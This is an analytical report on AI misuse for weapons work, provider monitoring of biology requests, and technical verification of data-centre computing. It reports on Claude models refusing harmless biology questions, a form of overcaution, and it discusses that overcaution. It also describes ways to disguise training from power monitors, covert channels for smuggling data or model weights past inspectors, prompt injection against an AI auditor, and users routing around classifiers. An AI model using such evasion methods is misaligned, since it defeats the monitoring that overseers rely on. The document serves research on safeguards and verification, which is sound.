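In the weapons tests, each model wrote software to fly a small simulated drone. It received a written brief, tried its code in a fixed number of launches (usually twelve), and could revise the code after seeing each launch's result. Wind, distances and other conditions varied between launches, but every model faced the same set. The task of flying into a vehicle had nine levels of difficulty with five trials at each, for a total of 9 × 5 × 12 = 540 launches per model.

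Other tests measured how well models could find people. The models had to work out where someone had taken a photograph, using only the image, and where someone lived, using a week of their Twitter posts. In the table, the Mythos models belong to Anthropic's most powerful class, and Sonnet 5 is less capable than Opus 5.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
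| Hit a vehicle, easiest setting | 80% | 70% | 53% | 5% | 15% |
| Hit a vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Drop a load within 5 m of a still target | almost 100% | 92% | almost 100% | 92% | 83% |
| Drop a load within 5 m of a moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | under 50% | 53% |
| Locate a photograph (median error) | 181 km | 37 km | 47 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Locate a writer's home (median error) | 22 km | 20 km | 21 km | 31 km | 26 km |

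Kimi K3 was much closer to the best Claude models at finding people than at hitting vehicles. In the easiest vehicle setting, it hit the target in nine of 60 launches (15%), which accounted for nearly all its hits in the whole task. It also failed badly when the simulation interfered with the drone's satellite navigation, with the drone ending more than 100 metres from its destination. In the writer test, its typical error was only about 6 km worse than the best model's. Always guessing New York City would have given an error of 727 km.

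Each trial's twelve launches came from one coding session, so the gap between 70% and 53% for the two Mythos models is based on only five sessions each. Anthropic didn't measure uplift, which is how much more people can achieve with a model than without one. It also ran the drone tests entirely in simulation. It calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling", because the models worked alone, without the internet or a human engineer. That is probably right for writing software but less clear for building weapons, since real hardware fails in ways that a simulator leaves out. The Yemeni group's test of a real rocket apparently failed even though the group had both Claude and human engineers.

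Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of Kimi K3, because, according to The Next Web, it accuses Moonshot of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude and of using Claude to train Moonshot's own models. But British and American government testers also found that Kimi K3 was behind the best American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to between 28 and 29. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

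Being behind matters less for a model that anyone can download. Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot had released the model's files in July and that seven hosting companies were already offering it. A hosting company could monitor its customers much as Anthropic does, but nobody has to use one. In its assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, the American testing centre CAISI (2026) warned that users can get around an open-weight model's safeguards when they run it themselves.

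Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, about the memory of 20 H100 chips. That is slightly more than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone own without declaring them. A weapons group could declare the chips and run the model legally, or it could run a smaller model on few enough chips that it wouldn't have to declare them.

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how long provider monitoring can hold back a new capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match the scores of earlier closed ones. On 3 December 2026, a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. On hacking tasks, the gap is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Neither figure measures weapons design, where the drone results suggest the gap may be wider. But if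 that gap is similarly short, a company that blocks weapons work on its newest model delays a determined group by less than a year, until an open-weight model catches up. Governments can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

### Ordinary military uses

Long before these cases came to light, *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that AI policy debate focused too narrowly on whether AI might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper considered this danger hypothetical, while armies were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. It cited Israeli systems such as Lavender, which used personal data to help select targets in Gaza. These systems weren't general-purpose models like Claude, but the paper saw them as a precedent for how armies would use such models.

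In their view, the narrow focus also led to the wrong rules. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Khlaaf and colleagues argued that the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do, and that the order would miss current military uses because almost no existing model passed the threshold.

That criticism has held up well, since people used Claude for missile and drone software without training a large model. At least one leading company, Anthropic, has also begun to treat conventional weapons and targeting as risks in their own right, with new classifiers and tests. But the older concern looks less hypothetical than it did in 2024, since the same threat report describes biological research that worried Anthropic enough to ban the scientists involved.

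The remedies that Khlaaf and colleagues proposed fit the new evidence less well. They wanted policymakers to consider having personal data removed from training data, because an enemy could use it to find and target people. This wouldn't have stopped the four weapons projects, which mainly needed a good programmer, and it might not do much to prevent targeting either. To check whether models were recalling the writers in its location test from training, Anthropic gave them 185 of the pseudonyms without any posts, and none of the models did better than guessing New York. The models seem to have inferred where people lived from clues in their posts, such as the names of streets and student halls. But the data set was anonymous and dated from 2010, so the result may not apply to people whose names and addresses are widely available online.

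Khlaaf and colleagues also suggested that it may be necessary to keep military AI separate from commercial models, chiefly for security. Separation might also help monitors, because military work on a commercial model would then stand out. But by 2026 the American military was using Claude for intelligence and to help select targets for strikes on Iran, according to press reports collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

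## Research and purchasing that looked ordinary

Anyone who read enough of the requests about missiles and attack drones could tell that the users were working on weapons. In the same report, Anthropic described five cases of biological research in which its investigators couldn't tell whether the work was for weapons, even after reading the requests. The company does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because publishing them could put the scientists in danger. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times about one of the cases.

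### Five biology cases

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks. The applicants planned *gain-of-function* research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. They wanted to study changes that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system. This could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic investigated because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. It connected the request to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Claude later helped edit documents that led Anthropic to infer that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

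Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Bird flu has killed roughly half the people with confirmed infections, though it doesn't yet spread efficiently between people. The work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create a dangerous strain. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block work on creating such viruses, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. Anthropic judges that these gave mostly clerical help. The researcher was affiliated with a credible institution but hid their identity and location, and their group probably had samples of the virus.

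In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The applicant proposed to find a gene that the virus uses to shut down an immune defence, and to confirm that deleting the gene weakens the virus in mice. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was a weaker virus. But knowing which genes defeat the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen them. The applicant was a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live viruses. It used an account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers.

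The classifier also hardly interfered with two projects on venoms and toxins. One researcher compiled an atlas of venom components from several animal groups and built software to design improved versions. The stated goal was new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also covered paralysing agents related to toxins under export controls. The goal is believable, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. The other researcher was redesigning toxins for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep some proteins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so it largely ignored new compounds with plausible medical uses.

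Some of the facts outside the text are much stronger evidence than others. Anthropic bars users in some countries, so any scientist there, even one who studies crop diseases, has to hide their location to use Claude. A disguised account therefore shows that the user broke Anthropic's rules but is weak evidence of weapons work. The military institute is better evidence, though armies also develop vaccines for their soldiers. The request for vague progress reports may be the most suggestive fact in the five cases, but ordinary official secrecy could also explain it. The scientists might not know the purpose of their work, as some at Biopreparat apparently did not.

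Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, told The New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. His description goes well beyond what Anthropic concluded. He may be right, but the published evidence doesn't establish that any of the five projects was for weapons.

Anthropic could ban the accounts without settling the question. In both toxin cases, for example, it said it banned the users because they came from unsupported countries. It could not give that reason for banning a scientist who did the same research in a country where Anthropic sells Claude.

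### The procurement manager

A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude find suppliers, compare prices, and draft requests for quotes and tender documents. The user was looking for several thousand solar wafers for spacecraft, oxygen systems for aircrew, and German magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), which were supposedly for civilian biomedical work. The user was also buying encryption systems and had a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

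Anthropic calls each of these requests "individually mundane", and a university purchasing clerk might ask Claude for much the same things. Investigators saw the pattern when they read the requests together. The user kept looking for European goods through intermediaries in other countries, for delivery to Russia, with emails that obscured who would ultimately use the goods.

The user's briefings to the bureau's director, however, openly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. An investigator who happened to read one would not have needed to see the pattern across the other requests to recognize the evasion. A more careful buyer would have written the briefings without Claude, leaving only the ordinary requests in the record.

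Even with the briefings, Anthropic couldn't establish how every item on the list would be used. The user cited contracts with the Russian government or defence companies for some orders, but Anthropic couldn't confirm that the customers for other orders had any connection to either. So it had strong evidence that the user was evading trade controls, but much weaker evidence that a particular magnetometer would end up in a weapon.

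### What the text leaves out

Cases like these suggest that a monitor needs some information about the user, a way to link requests to one another, and a rule for acting when the purpose remains in doubt.

Resellers make it harder to identify who is using a model. In the orthopoxvirus case, Anthropic's records were tied to the reseller's account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account mixed requests from more than a dozen customers, so a history that looked suspicious might combine the requests of several harmless people, and one worrying customer might go unnoticed among the rest.

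Services that keep no records make it harder to link requests over time. The chikungunya platform used such a service. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's customers could still reach Claude through partners that kept no data.

Many customers have good reasons to want no records. According to Anthropic, companies in regulated industries may hold privileged legal material or drug-safety reports that only certain people are allowed to see, so it developed the scheme in which customers store the conversations themselves. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. These schemes preserve the history within one company. But a project spread over several companies would leave records in several places, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its systems could connect them.

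Linking requests across AI providers is harder still. The developer of the chikungunya platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic would then see only the harmless part of a project, while the competitor would see a few difficult questions without the rest. Anthropic shared its findings with the other affected companies only after its own investigation. Routine sharing would catch more cases but would also expose customers' unpublished research to more companies.

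The rule for acting under doubt can be written as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that a user is dangerous, H the harm that a refusal would prevent, and C the cost of refusing an honest user. Refusing is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is 10,000 times C, refusal makes sense when p is above about one in 10,000. Anthropic told The New York Times that it erred on the side of caution because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences, which implies that H is very large.

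H includes only the harm that refusal prevents. If the user can get nearly the same answer from an open-weight model, H is much smaller and the case for refusing is weaker. C depends on the action. A refusal wastes an honest scientist's afternoon, a ban could interrupt months of work, and a report to a government could end a career. So it is reasonable to refuse on fairly weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before a ban or a report.

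Each company currently sets its own rules. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails for such cases. A user refused by one company can switch to a more permissive one, as the chikungunya platform did automatically.

### How many alarms are real

Almost all users are harmless, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a billion people use an AI service and one in a million, or 1,000 people, is dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 dangerous users and about a million harmless ones. Only about 0.1% of the roughly 1,001,000 alarms would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years for one person working full time.

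A second check helps a lot if it relies on different evidence, such as the user's institution or earlier requests. Suppose it confirms 90% of real alarms and only 1% of false ones, and human investigators then do equally well on the alarms it confirms.

| After this stage | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
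| Second check | 891 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| Investigation | 802 | about 100 | 89% |

One person spending ten minutes on each alarm would need about a year to review those left after the second check, though a real biology case would take far longer than ten minutes. The extra stages also cause the system to miss 198 of the 1,000 dangerous users instead of ten.

The improvement depends on the checks making different mistakes. If the second check were another program reading the same text, it might wrongly flag the same harmless questions. If it confirmed half of the false alarms, about 500,000 harmless users would remain flagged, and fewer than 0.2% of the alarms would be real. Dangerous users who disguised their requests well might also get past both programs.

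The 99% detection rate is too high for ambiguous work. In three of the five biology cases, the classifier's rules allowed most or all of the work.

Investigators can also start with a smaller group where dangerous users are more common. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had notable dual-use potential. Nobody knows whether any was for weapons. If one was, the rate would be about 3%, nearly 30,000 times the rate in the example above. A small team can also read 35 projects carefully.

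### Blocked scientists

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance to people who ask many questions about biology. A biologist who sends 1,000 harmless requests a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of setting off at least one that year. Actual rates for biology have sometimes been far higher.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in its most powerful class, in June 2026. The company says it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at launch, knowing that many would be harmless. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocked requests normally went to a weaker model, Opus 5.

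A test on seconds0.pages.dev used 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43, or 36%. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120. The 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it isn't the rate an ordinary user would have seen. The results by subject suggest that the classifier was mostly detecting biology.

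A classifier that mostly detects the subject is nearly useless for finding a weapons project among biologists. If the 35 research efforts mentioned earlier were all in virology and one was for weapons, a classifier that caught 99% of weapons projects and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would raise correct alarms about 97% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 73% of the others, as it did with the virology questions, its alarms would be correct less than 4% of the time, which is hardly better than picking a project at random.

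Anthropic acknowledged that it had made its safeguards too stringent and said it was working to reduce false alarms in biology, according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and in its own tests the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. This is a big improvement for students and patients asking about lab results. But the company didn't publish how many of the remaining blocks were mistakes or how many additional dangerous requests might now get through, so the 85% figure can't be read as an error rate.

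Fable 5 still blocked much of virology, toxicology and molecular design after the update, so Anthropic said it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026, but gives no figures. Anthropic blocks dual-use work on purpose, so it may well count a refusal to help a vaccine researcher with a virus as correct, even if the researcher considers it a false alarm. A false-alarm rate means little unless the company also explains which requests it intends to block. Anthropic also warns on that page that files or search results can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious, and that it charges for biology requests blocked before the model answers.

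Scientists have complained about other Claude models too. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher describes a week in which Claude Opus refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September the researcher and a colleague asked six models how laboratories remove human DNA from patients' samples, which makes it easier to find the microbes behind an infection. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered.

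The colleague, an expert on the method, scored the best answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85% and the answer from Opus 5 at 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. One question scored by one judge can't establish which model is best at biology. But the refusal didn't keep the information from anyone, and if a scientist switched permanently to an open-weight model, Anthropic would no longer see their questions.

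### Vetting users in advance

Companies can avoid some of these refusals by vetting scientists before giving them access, an approach usually called *trusted access*. Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that this was the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. A classifier can't reliably infer a toxicologist's intent from a technical question, so it can't allow the medical work while blocking the harmful work. If the company already knows who the toxicologist is and what the laboratory does, it has less to infer from the question.

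OpenAI has several schemes of this kind. *Life science research special access program* says that OpenAI's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. OpenAI considers selected institutions' biosafety and security controls and intended uses before relaxing these safeguards for them. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations for information about themselves and their proposed uses. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that a separate model for biology and drug discovery has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026.

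Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. Its *Expanding support for scientists* reports that in late August 2026 biologists and chemists were still limited to weaker models, though the company had enrolled the first participants in a scheme it was developing with the US government. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that vetted organisations can now use its most capable model for life sciences.

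Vetting also makes the remaining alarms more likely to be real. Suppose that professional biologists caused 90% of the million false alarms in the earlier example, and that vetting cleared all of these biologists without admitting anyone dangerous. About 100,000 false alarms would remain, and the share of alarms that were real would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The second check would have about a tenth as many alarms to review, and the investigators about a sixth as many.

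The schemes should work best against individuals and small groups who can't show they belong to a real laboratory. A state weapons programme is harder to exclude, because it may have real institutes with qualified staff and good safety controls. The bird flu researcher apparently belonged to a credible institution, and Biopreparat made real medicines. The company could ask about each project, but it would then be judging grant applications much like the ones Anthropic found ambiguous.

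Weber wants to restrict the most capable models to trusted researchers and deny them to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea, which he says continue to develop biological weapons. A rule based on nationality is easier to apply than one based on purpose, but it would exclude many honest scientists if Anthropic's 35 research efforts are at all typical. Both those scientists and anyone working on a weapon could still use open-weight models.

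Approved users need monitoring too, since a vetted laboratory can later start a new project or have its login details stolen. A vetting mistake could be more serious than a missed alarm, because an approved virologist gets more detailed answers than the classifier would otherwise allow.

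## Proving what a data centre computed

Anthropic found weapons work by reading its customers' requests. A government is unlikely to let a rival state do the same in the government's own data centres, which hold commercial and military secrets. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check how another state uses its chips while learning as little else as possible. The simplest method is to measure electricity use. The most ambitious is to record everything that enters and leaves a data centre and then repeat part of the computation.

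### What electricity use reveals

When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate and exchange results in step, repeating the cycle about once a second. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Power use during inference has no such rhythm, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes its fluctuations as random.

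One power meter for the whole site may be enough to detect the rhythm of training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and a program that follows the rhythm as it drifts. From five minutes of data, at just two readings a second, the program detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Of the eight ways tested to hide a training run, only one worked. Varying the amount of work wildly from one cycle to the next hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the program still caught at least 87% of these runs, at a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model this way.

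Those figures come from a mathematical model of a data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements from one real chip, an Nvidia H200. They clamped a probe around its power cables and took ten million readings a second. From five seconds of data, their program told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The best disguise inserted small updates to a model between long stretches of ordinary inference. The program detected this 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time once Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule aimed at it. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

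Inspectors could also use the sensors already built into AI chips, which measure temperature, power and memory use, among other things. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings to identify training with 98.2% accuracy, though accuracy fell to 43–87% for the hardest disguised cases. However, the operator's own software reads the sensors, so inspectors would need some guarantee that nobody had altered the readings.

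Together, these results are fairly good evidence that inspectors could spot a large training run without seeing any data. But none of these methods can distinguish medical work from weapons work. A model does almost the same arithmetic for each token, whatever the text is about, so a page about a vaccine and a page about a nerve agent take about the same power to produce. Rahman and Tajdari consider this an advantage because the readings can't leak the content of the work.

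Many large models are a partial exception, because each token passes through only a few parts of the model, and the choice of parts depends on the text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from these choices. A detailed enough probe might therefore reveal the subject of the work, but it would also reveal much else, so a state would have as much reason to refuse the probe as to refuse to hand over the text.

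### Recording what enters and leaves

Arms inspectors have sometimes learned a lot by monitoring what leaves a site. *If you can't trust then verify* gives the example of American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a similar check on the data entering and leaving data centres, except that inspectors wouldn't see its contents.

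They would get a *hash* instead. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single letter of the file, the hash comes out completely different, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. An inspector who holds the hash can therefore check later whether a file is the original. The system would work like this:

1. Recording devices sit on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world. Guards and cameras make sure that there is no other way out.
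2. As traffic passes, the devices calculate hashes and send them to the inspectors. The operator stores the traffic itself.
3. The operator declares what work the data centre did, including which model ran and on what inputs.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching traffic to a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes.
5. The facility runs the declared model on the recorded inputs and compares its answers with the recorded ones.
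6. The inspectors learn whether everything matched.

The inspectors get the hashes before the operator finds out which records the inspectors want, so the operator finds out too late to invent innocent replacements.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the recording device in detail and only sketched the later steps. Their main problem was that neither state would trust a chip made by the other, so their design uses glass splitters, which divide the light in a fibre-optic cable so that both sides get the same signal. The operator can see everything that goes to the inspectors and confirm that it contains only hashes. An operator could hide information in the arbitrary numbers in network messages, so the device overwrites them with random numbers that both sides helped to generate.

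Hashes can still reveal secrets if each one covers too little text. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If every hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the inspectors could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes and identify the token by finding the match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest covering at least ten tokens at a time, which leaves far too many combinations to try.

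Storing the traffic would be affordable. A data centre with 100,000 chips might send out 1,260 petabytes a year in the least efficient format. Hard drives to store that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site.

Cankaya and colleagues have tested the design in a software simulation but not yet on real hardware. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while one cable at a large data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, some 2,600 times as much. Stock exchanges and armies already use equipment that records or filters traffic at such speeds, so the gap looks like an engineering problem that money could solve. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

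A harder problem is that an operator could hide messages in the model's answers. Models choose their words partly at random, and a re-run can't check every choice perfectly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. With 200,000 chips at full capacity, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. An operator could also send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at chosen moments.

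They worry less about the slow channels, because the results of most large computations are far too big to send through them. But in weapons work, a useful result can be short. A page of dimensions for a missile part is about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, so an operator could send it out through faked failures in less than a month.

### Re-running a sample

Inspectors can't check everything, but checking a random sample can be surprisingly effective. *TensorCommitments* (2026) calls re-running a large model for every answer prohibitively expensive. Mathematical proofs of each answer would avoid the re-run, but the paper says they can take minutes per request.

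Suppose the operator has falsely declared 3,000 batches of recorded work, and inspectors re-run each batch with a probability of 0.1%. The chance of missing each false batch is 0.999, so the chance of missing all of them is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Cankaya and colleagues give a similar example, in which 0.1% of all records are false and 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding one.

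The result depends heavily on how much the operator has to hide:

| Falsely declared batches | 0.1% re-run | 1% re-run | 10% re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 96% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A secret training run would probably fill many thousands of batches, but a weapons project might fill far fewer. Cankaya and colleagues assume that 100,000 chips can produce 200 million tokens a second. If a batch is 100,000 tokens, about as long as a short book, the site could produce 300 batches, or 30 million tokens, in less than a fifth of a second. Inspectors who re-ran 0.1% of the site's work would have only a 26% chance of noticing any of those 300.

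Even these figures rest on several assumptions:

- The devices recorded every batch, and the operator couldn't predict or influence the choice of sample.
- The operator has to produce every batch that the inspectors ask for. An operator who could claim to have lost a file would lose the awkward ones.
- A re-run always exposes a false batch. If it did so only half the time, the 95% would fall to 78%.
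- An honest batch always passes. Otherwise inspectors will find mismatches at every site, and a mismatch will prove very little.

It is difficult to get exactly the same output by running a model again on the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Chips may change the order depending on what else they are doing. Occasionally the difference is enough to change a word in the model's output, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

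One solution is to tolerate small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the operator saves a compact record of the model's internal calculations, and the checker accepts anything close enough. The record takes up only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, and checking was much faster than the original computation. However, the method is aimed at companies that secretly substitute another model for the one their customers paid for. A government that designed its cheating around the test would be harder to catch.

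The other solution is to make the calculations exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that does this for a leading model, supposedly with little loss of speed. A reader commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objects that this is harder across a whole fleet of chips, because every library, compiler and custom program would have to behave identically, and any update could make the results differ. The objection seems strongest for training, which involves more software. For inference, DeepSeek's experience suggests the problem is manageable.

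The re-runs also need a location. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the states would build and guard together, where neither could see the other's data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order". In a working paper for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya tries to reduce the trust required. The confidential data would stay inside the monitored site, in a sealed environment, and several independently made computers would repeat the critical calculations. If someone had tampered with one, its results would differ from the others'.

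### True, permitted and complete

Even if all of this works and every batch in the sample matches, the inspectors know only that the declared model produced the recorded answers, not whether any of those answers helped to design a missile.

A state has three separate things to show: that its declaration is true, that the declared work is permitted, and that no other chips exist. It could fully show one of these and fail to show the others.

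| What a state has to show | How inspectors could check | How a weapons group might get through |
|---|---|---|
| Its declaration is true | Hashes and re-runs | Declare its work truthfully as inference |
| The declared work is permitted | Somebody, or an AI system, reads the content | Disguise the purpose |
| It has no other chips | Chip tracking and intelligence | Use chips that nobody has found |

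Baker and colleagues use much the same division, but add that the declaration must also account for everything the known data centres did. Inspectors could check this by adding up chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the confirmed work accounts for 99% of them, 24,000 remain, enough to run 1,000 chips around the clock. That would tightly limit secret training of a frontier model but leave ample computing power for a weapons project.

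The fingerprinting design checks whether the declaration is true. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to deal with hidden chips and decide what to permit. If a rocket engineer sent requests to an approved model, the records would be accurate and every re-run would confirm them. In his working paper, Cankaya calls the secret use of approved models for forbidden purposes the most challenging violation to defend against. He doubts that totals such as training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would reveal much about it.

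The records would still be valuable to anyone checking for weapons work, because they prevent the text from being changed later. An operator who had to show the engineer's requests to a reader couldn't replace them with harmless ones.

### A reader that reports only a verdict

Someone has to read the work to find out whether it was permitted. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that a representative of the inspecting state could read it in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember. They add that an AI agent might later replace the representative and share only its conclusion. An AI agent could also read far more than a person could.

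*Auditor in a box*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a working prototype of this kind of reader. An open-weight model runs inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor that outsiders can't look into and that proves which program it is running. The two sides first sign a plan stating what the model will look for and what it may report. The inspected side then sends in its data encrypted. The output can be as small as a single yes-or-no bit.

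The signed plan also limits the inspectors. According to *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a short paper on the same method, the system never evaluates questions outside the agreed scope, and any change needs new signatures from both sides. An inspector who had agreed to look for biological weapons couldn't start searching for political opinions without the other side's signature.

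**Defining forbidden work.** Two states would need a definition that an AI model could apply to a text. A ban by subject, such as one on all work to make viruses more transmissible, is fairly easy to apply but would also stop some vaccine research. A ban by purpose would allow that research, but the purpose may not be evident from the text, as Anthropic found with its five biology cases. One compromise, close to an example that Cankaya gives, is to forbid help with the most dangerous subjects except to approved users. The model would then need to identify only the subject and the user. Inspectors would still need another way to check what the approved users were doing.

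Missiles are harder to deal with, because many states design them legally and wouldn't agree to stop. They might agree to keep this work out of data centres they declare civilian. That would be a usable rule, but the same work could continue at military sites.

**Limiting what gets out.** Even one-bit verdicts can leak data if there are enough of them. If the 100,000-chip site above ran at full capacity and the reader checked 0.1% of its batches, the reader would check about 173,000 batches a day. If it gave a verdict on each one, someone who had rigged it could use the pattern of verdicts to send out about 21 kilobytes a day, or seven pages of text. A single verdict on the whole day's sample would limit the leak to one bit a day, but if that verdict was "violation", the inspectors wouldn't know which batch was responsible.

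Both states could measure how often the reader makes mistakes by planting fake weapons projects and harmless look-alikes in the traffic and counting how many it got right. Harack and colleagues recommend that states keep parts of their tests secret so that nobody can prepare for them. The tests would have to be large, because a reader that flagged none of 3,000 harmless batches could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At 173,000 batches a day, that would mean about 173 false alarms daily, probably far more than the number of correct ones.

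A false alarm between rival states could be dangerous. *Auditor in a box* proposes an appeal, in which the accused side gives the reader more context, such as the rest of a conversation, and a public log records every attempt. It argues that a wrongly accused party always has some evidence that would clear it. That is plausible if the reader misunderstood a news story or a novel, but less so for research on a virus, where an innocent laboratory might have no evidence beyond its own assurances. Cankaya wants the states to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more, that would end in a finding of either a technical fault or deliberate cheating. He doesn't yet specify the steps, and asks experts for suggestions.

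**Preventing manipulation.** A user could add a sentence to a document telling the reader to report nothing wrong, which is known as *prompt injection*. Because the reader is an open-weight model, the inspected state could test sentences on its own copy until one worked. A commenter on *Auditor in a box* suggests using five models from five countries and accepting the majority's answer. This would help, although a sentence that works on one model may also work on others. The same commenter worries that the inspected state could feed the reader false data. The hashes would largely prevent this, since the reader could reject any text that didn't match them.

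The sealed hardware may not be secure enough either. *Auditor in a box* acknowledges that researchers have found attacks on such hardware, and that the United States and China would have to be more careful than two customers of the same cloud company. Cankaya doesn't expect either government to rely on commercial chips with built-in protections, so he prefers several independent machines.

Anthropic's difficulty with users who hide their purpose or split up their work would remain even with a perfect reader.

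### How close the technology is

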